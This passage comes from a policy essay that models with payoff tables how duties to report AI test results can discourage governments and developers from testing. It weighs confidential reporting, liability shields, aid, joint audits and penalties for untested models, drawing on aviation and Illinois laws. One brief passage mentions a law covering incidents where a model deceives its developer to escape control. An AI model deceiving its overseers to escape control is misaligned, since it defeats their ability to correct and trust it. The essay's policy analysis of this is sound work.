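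Wording the treaty to also cover results held by companies in State A's territory would fix this. If the company obeyed, the result would come out whether or not ministers had read it. State A would then get −20 from declining the offer and −8 from accepting it, so it would accept. But the company would have to decide whether to run its next test knowing that foreign governments would see the result. It would probably still run the tests it needed to build and sell the model, but it would be more likely to skip a test meant mainly to find dangers, particularly if foreign governments were also large customers.

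### What if nobody can enforce the duty?

The argument holds only if the reporting duty has some force, but no foreign government or court can make State A open its files. If State A intends to ignore the duty, it tests as it would have without the duty and tells the treaty body that it has nothing to report. The duty then wouldn't cause strategic ignorance, but it wouldn't produce any information either. The Soviet Union's biological weapons declarations are an example of this outcome.

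Even if no outside body can enforce a treaty's reporting duty, the duty can still put pressure on a government at home. Once a state has ratified the treaty, a legislator can ask ministers whether they have complied, and an official who knows of an unreported result has a legal reason to object. In some countries, a citizen could take the matter to court. Ministers who expect such questions will take the duty seriously, and they may prefer to have no results to report. The same treaty would change nothing in a country where nobody can question the government, so a duty to report what is known could reduce testing in open states but not in closed ones.

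## What could keep states testing?

Under a duty to report its results, State A gets −9 from testing a new model and −5 from not testing, so it would test if the payoff from testing rose by just over 4 relative to not testing. Other governments could bring this about by responding less harshly to a state that reports bad news, by helping it, by sending their own testers, or by making it worse for a state to have no result.

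Getting State A to run a good test is harder. State A gains 60 from early warning but loses 100 to the penalty after a report, so it is worse off whenever a test finds a danger and would rather run one that finds little. The table compares the full cyber test with the quiz that catches one dangerous model in ten, assuming that other governments accept a clean result from either as proof of safety.

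| Penalty after a report | Full test | Quiz | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 | −1.8 | −5 |
| 70 | −3 | −1.2 | −5 |
| 50 | 1 | −0.8 | −5 |

State A prefers the full test to no test when the penalty is below 80, but it prefers the full test to the quiz only below 60, where finding a danger leaves it better off than missing one. At a penalty of 70, a government that privately puts the chance of danger above 40 percent still prefers no test to the full one. Below 60, the most worried governments have the most to gain from testing.

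### Keeping results apart from blame

A state faces a smaller penalty for reporting a test result when there are limits on how others may use it. Aviation has long had such limits. Annex 13 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires the country where an airliner crashes to investigate, solely to prevent future accidents, and to keep the investigation separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability. Investigators may not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Without this protection, witnesses might stop talking to investigators.

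States often fail to complete these investigations properly. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that only 63 percent of accident reports from investigations between 2019 and 2023 met states' obligations. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says criminal proceedings are the most common cause of delay, because some states suspend the safety investigation until the criminal case ends. Keeping safety investigations separate from blame therefore tends to fail when a government most wants to punish someone. But IATA also suggests an innocent explanation, which is that crashes have become so rare that many states have lost the capacity to investigate them.

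Outsiders may never learn of a near miss unless someone reports it, which makes it more like an AI test result than a crash is. In 1975, after a crash in Virginia killed 92 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and others to report safety problems. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), most aviation organisations opposed the scheme. They believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted data they had given it for an earlier study. The FAA then asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports as an "honest broker". NASA had no power to punish pilots.

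NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before passing on their lessons. The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report their own violations within 10 days (*Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, FAA, 2021). The waiver covers only inadvertent violations by people with no other violation in the previous five years, and it excludes crimes and accidents. The 10 days run from when the person knew or should have known of the violation, so a pilot can't extend the deadline by choosing not to find out.

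The original waiver was broader and protected everyone involved in an incident once anyone had reported it. In 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing it because it hindered enforcement. The president of a pilots' association called this "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance", and Bond settled for a compromise. Pilots' groups credited the waiver with much of the scheme's success, but they also benefited from it. An evaluation that year found the scheme had increased the flow of safety information, but that finding doesn't show how much of the increase came from the waiver.

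A treaty body could receive State A's result in confidence, as NASA receives safety reports from pilots. It could then warn software companies and hospitals without naming the source, and publish only the fact that State A had tested. State A would be in much the same position as if it had no duty to report. It would test as long as the chance of a leak was below about 58 percent, and it would prefer the full test to the quiz.

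Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, though. NASA receives reports from pilots all over the United States, but so few countries build frontier models that a warning about an unusual capability might identify State A. The FAA can also commit itself not to punish a pilot, but nobody can easily hold State A's rivals to a similar commitment. A rival government that learned of the danger could ban State A's model and give some other reason. Some restrictions might also be sensible precautions, which a rule against blame shouldn't prevent.

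### Should developers that test be safe from lawsuits?

A government can offer similar protection to domestic companies, whose test results it may need. Dana proposes relieving firms of some liability if they test, and expects them to test the products that expose them to the most liability, including those they suspect are dangerous. The opposite happens in Bar-Gill and Porat's model, where a duty to disclose leads confident owners to investigate and worried owners to hold back.

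The relief would also give firms less reason to wait for a competitor to do the testing, since only firms that tested would receive it. Dana thinks the first participants would be hard to recruit and might need an extra incentive. In return, regulators could demand cooperation and disclosure that they couldn't expect from a purely voluntary scheme.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry must pay for radiation damage after an accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. They also acknowledge that capping compensation does not limit the harm itself.

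The Illinois General Assembly considered a broader liability shield in 2026. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered disasters in which a frontier model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly would have avoided liability if it had published and followed a safety protocol and released a summary of its test results with the model. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by letting a federal agency test its models.

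The bill would have given developers only a weak reason to test well. It let them design their own tests, and it waived both publication requirements if a developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer that looked less closely at a new version would have been less likely to foresee a difference. The exception for recklessness could also have discouraged testing, because a bad result before release would have helped victims prove that the developer knowingly took a risk.

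Critics objected that the liability shield would excuse wrongdoing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, said developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). Another law professor, Anat Lior, said intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI supported it, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill never passed the Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

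Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which protects test results more narrowly. The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. But deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, so developers can test for it without creating a reportable incident. The state also exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. Lawmakers amended the bill to make clear that it creates no civil liability, according to CNHI, a news publisher, but they didn't include the immunity that SB 3444 had offered.

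Legal protection for testing is easier to defend if it covers only the testing itself. A developer could face no penalty for discovering a danger but remain fully liable for releasing the model without dealing with it. State A could similarly ask other governments to respond less harshly to a danger it reports and fixes than to one it reports and ignores.

### Helping a state that reports bad news

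Help after an adverse report offsets the penalty. If good results clear State A, help worth just over 20 is enough to make it test. The help must be worth more than 40 for State A to prefer the full test to an accepted quiz.

Other governments could instead pay State A for each test, whatever the result. They would have to pay just over 4 per test, which on average costs them the same as giving help worth 20 after the one test in five that finds a danger. But State A could collect that payment by running the quiz. Help given only after a bad result gives State A some reason to run a test that can find a danger.

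A state has more reason to look for dangers if it expects help with what it finds. African countries reported more meningitis once reports could bring them vaccines. By early 2007, Indonesia had stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesia couldn't afford. In 2011, the WHO's members agreed that manufacturers using shared samples should contribute money and set aside some vaccines or other supplies for countries in need. Both cases are more about sharing information than looking for it.

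For AI, the help could be repairs to software that the model can exploit, or stronger safeguards on the model itself. A treaty could give reporting states priority for this help and set a deadline for it.

State A would have to trust the people helping it. To repair a flaw, they would need to know how the attack works, and one of them might pass that knowledge to an intelligence agency. They might also arrive too late or offer advice that State A's own engineers could have given.

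Rewards for reporting danger could also tempt a government to exaggerate. Donors could guard against this by repeating the test before sending expensive help.

### Joint testing and outside testers

If State A has to let outsiders test its model, it can no longer avoid a bad result by declining to look.

Aviation's rules for crash investigations offer a partial model. When an aircraft crashes abroad, the countries where it was designed, built and registered, and the country of its operator, may each send a representative to the investigation. These representatives can examine the wreckage and see all the relevant evidence, but they may not disclose findings without the investigating country's consent. This makes it harder for that country to ignore evidence, while leaving it some control over publication.

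If the country where the crash happened doesn't investigate, those countries can ask to take over. A country that asks and gets no reply within 30 days should investigate with whatever information it has. It may not get access to the crash site, though, so an uncooperative government can still keep investigators away from the best evidence.

ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, acknowledged this weakness in March 2026. It said some investigations had ended early or moved to other organisations, so final reports were delayed or never appeared. Under new guidance that applies from November 2028, a government with a conflict of interest may hand an investigation to another country or invite observers. Both steps are optional, so the governments with the most to hide can decline them.

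Joint testing would give State A something in return for opening its model. Suppose State A and a rival test each other's models and split the costs, so that State A still pays 1 in total. If State A must still report its own result, it would agree to joint testing when information about the rival's model is worth more than 4 to it. Rivals may value such information highly, since each wants to know what the other can do.

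Joint testing lets states learn about each other's models, which is also a reason to refuse it. Testers might steal secrets, and a government whose model is far ahead would reveal more than it learned. The American and British institutes have tested models together, but cooperation between close allies is weak evidence that rivals would do the same.

SB 315 offers one way to protect secrets. From 2028, it requires large developers in Illinois to hire an independent auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any American state. Developers may require auditors to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. They can't make the auditor's pay depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

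The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own published safety framework. If that framework promises only a shallow test, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran it without learning whether the model is dangerous. The penalties are also modest for companies with annual revenues above $500 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An arrangement between governments would need testers who could choose their own methods. It would also need a penalty for refusing those testers that was large enough to outweigh State A's reasons for refusing.

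### Making it costly to be untested

Other governments could treat an untested model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. This raises the penalty for having no report. To make State A run the full test, that penalty must rise from 5 to more than 9, or to more than 45 if a good result doesn't remove the penalty.

Europe applies this approach in its main chemicals law, adopted in 2006, which has an article titled "No data, no market". Companies that make or import a substance in quantity must register safety information before they can sell it, and the requirements grow with the amount. Under the American rules that Wagner criticised, by contrast, a company could gain by having no data.

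The United States applies similar pressure to foreign governments over aviation. The FAA assesses whether a country's aviation authority can oversee its airlines to international standards. If the authority can't, the country's airlines may not add new services to the United States. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India strengthened its oversight. A country can face the restriction for poor oversight alone, even if it hasn't had or reported a crash.

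India wanted access to the American market, but a small country that refused to admit untested AI models would have much less influence and might lose access to the models. Even a large group of countries would need to apply the rule to its own members' models, or other countries would see it as protection for domestic companies. The rule would also hurt governments like State D that can't test, unless other countries offered them access to a testing institute.

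The larger problem is that a government can escape the "untested" label by running a shallow test. A higher penalty for having no result gives State A more reason to run some test, but State A still prefers a shallow test to a full one if other governments accept a clean result from either.

They have good reason not to accept the quiz. Before any test, they think the model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and after a clean result from a quiz that catches only one dangerous model in ten, that chance is still more than 18 percent. If they kept a penalty of more than about 7.3 after a clean quiz, State A would prefer the full test to the quiz. They would also have to keep the penalty for no result above 9, or State A would stop testing altogether.

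This requires other governments to recognise a weak test. They would need to see its methods, including how much computing power the testers allowed and how hard they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Checking only that a state followed procedure can miss the problem. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima accident, which found that officials practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

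### Which measures work together?

The measures rely on trust and enforcement to different degrees.

| Measure | What it changes for State A | Need for trust | Need for enforcement | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on how others use results | Lowers the penalty of 100 after a report | High | Moderate | Governments punish State A on another pretext |
| Help after a bad report | Offsets part of that penalty | High | Low | Help arrives late or exposes secrets |
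| Joint or outside testing | Removes the option of staying ignorant for a penalty of 5 | High, especially between rivals | High if a state objects | State A refuses access or supplies a weaker model |
| Penalty for untested models | Raises the penalty of 5 for having no report | Low | High | State A runs a shallow test |

Other states could promise to limit how they use a reported finding, or to help the state that reports it, but that state has to report before it learns whether they will keep their promises. Governments that deal with one another often can build trust by reporting less damaging findings first. A penalty for untested models doesn't require this trust, so it may suit rivals better, but only if enough countries enforce it.

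Help and limits on use reinforce each other. If limits cut the penalty after a report from 100 to 70, and help is worth another 15, the net penalty is 55. State A then gets 0 from the full test, −0.9 from an accepted quiz and −5 from no test, so it runs the full test. At these levels, neither measure alone would get State A to run the full test.

Confidential reporting can conflict with a penalty for untested models, because other governments need to know who has tested. If State A tests its model but publishes nothing, they can't distinguish it from a state that never tested. An outside body could check State A's methods and publish only that the test met an agreed standard, which a quiz would not meet. State A would then avoid the "untested" label without revealing a bad result.

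The outside body would still have to decide what to do if it found a serious danger and State A did nothing about it. Disclosing every adverse result would subject State A to the original penalty again, but disclosing none could leave people in other countries exposed to a danger the body knew about. The body could set a deadline for repairs and tell State A before the test that it would warn others if State A missed the deadline. State A would then have reason to find the danger early, as long as it thought it could repair it in time.
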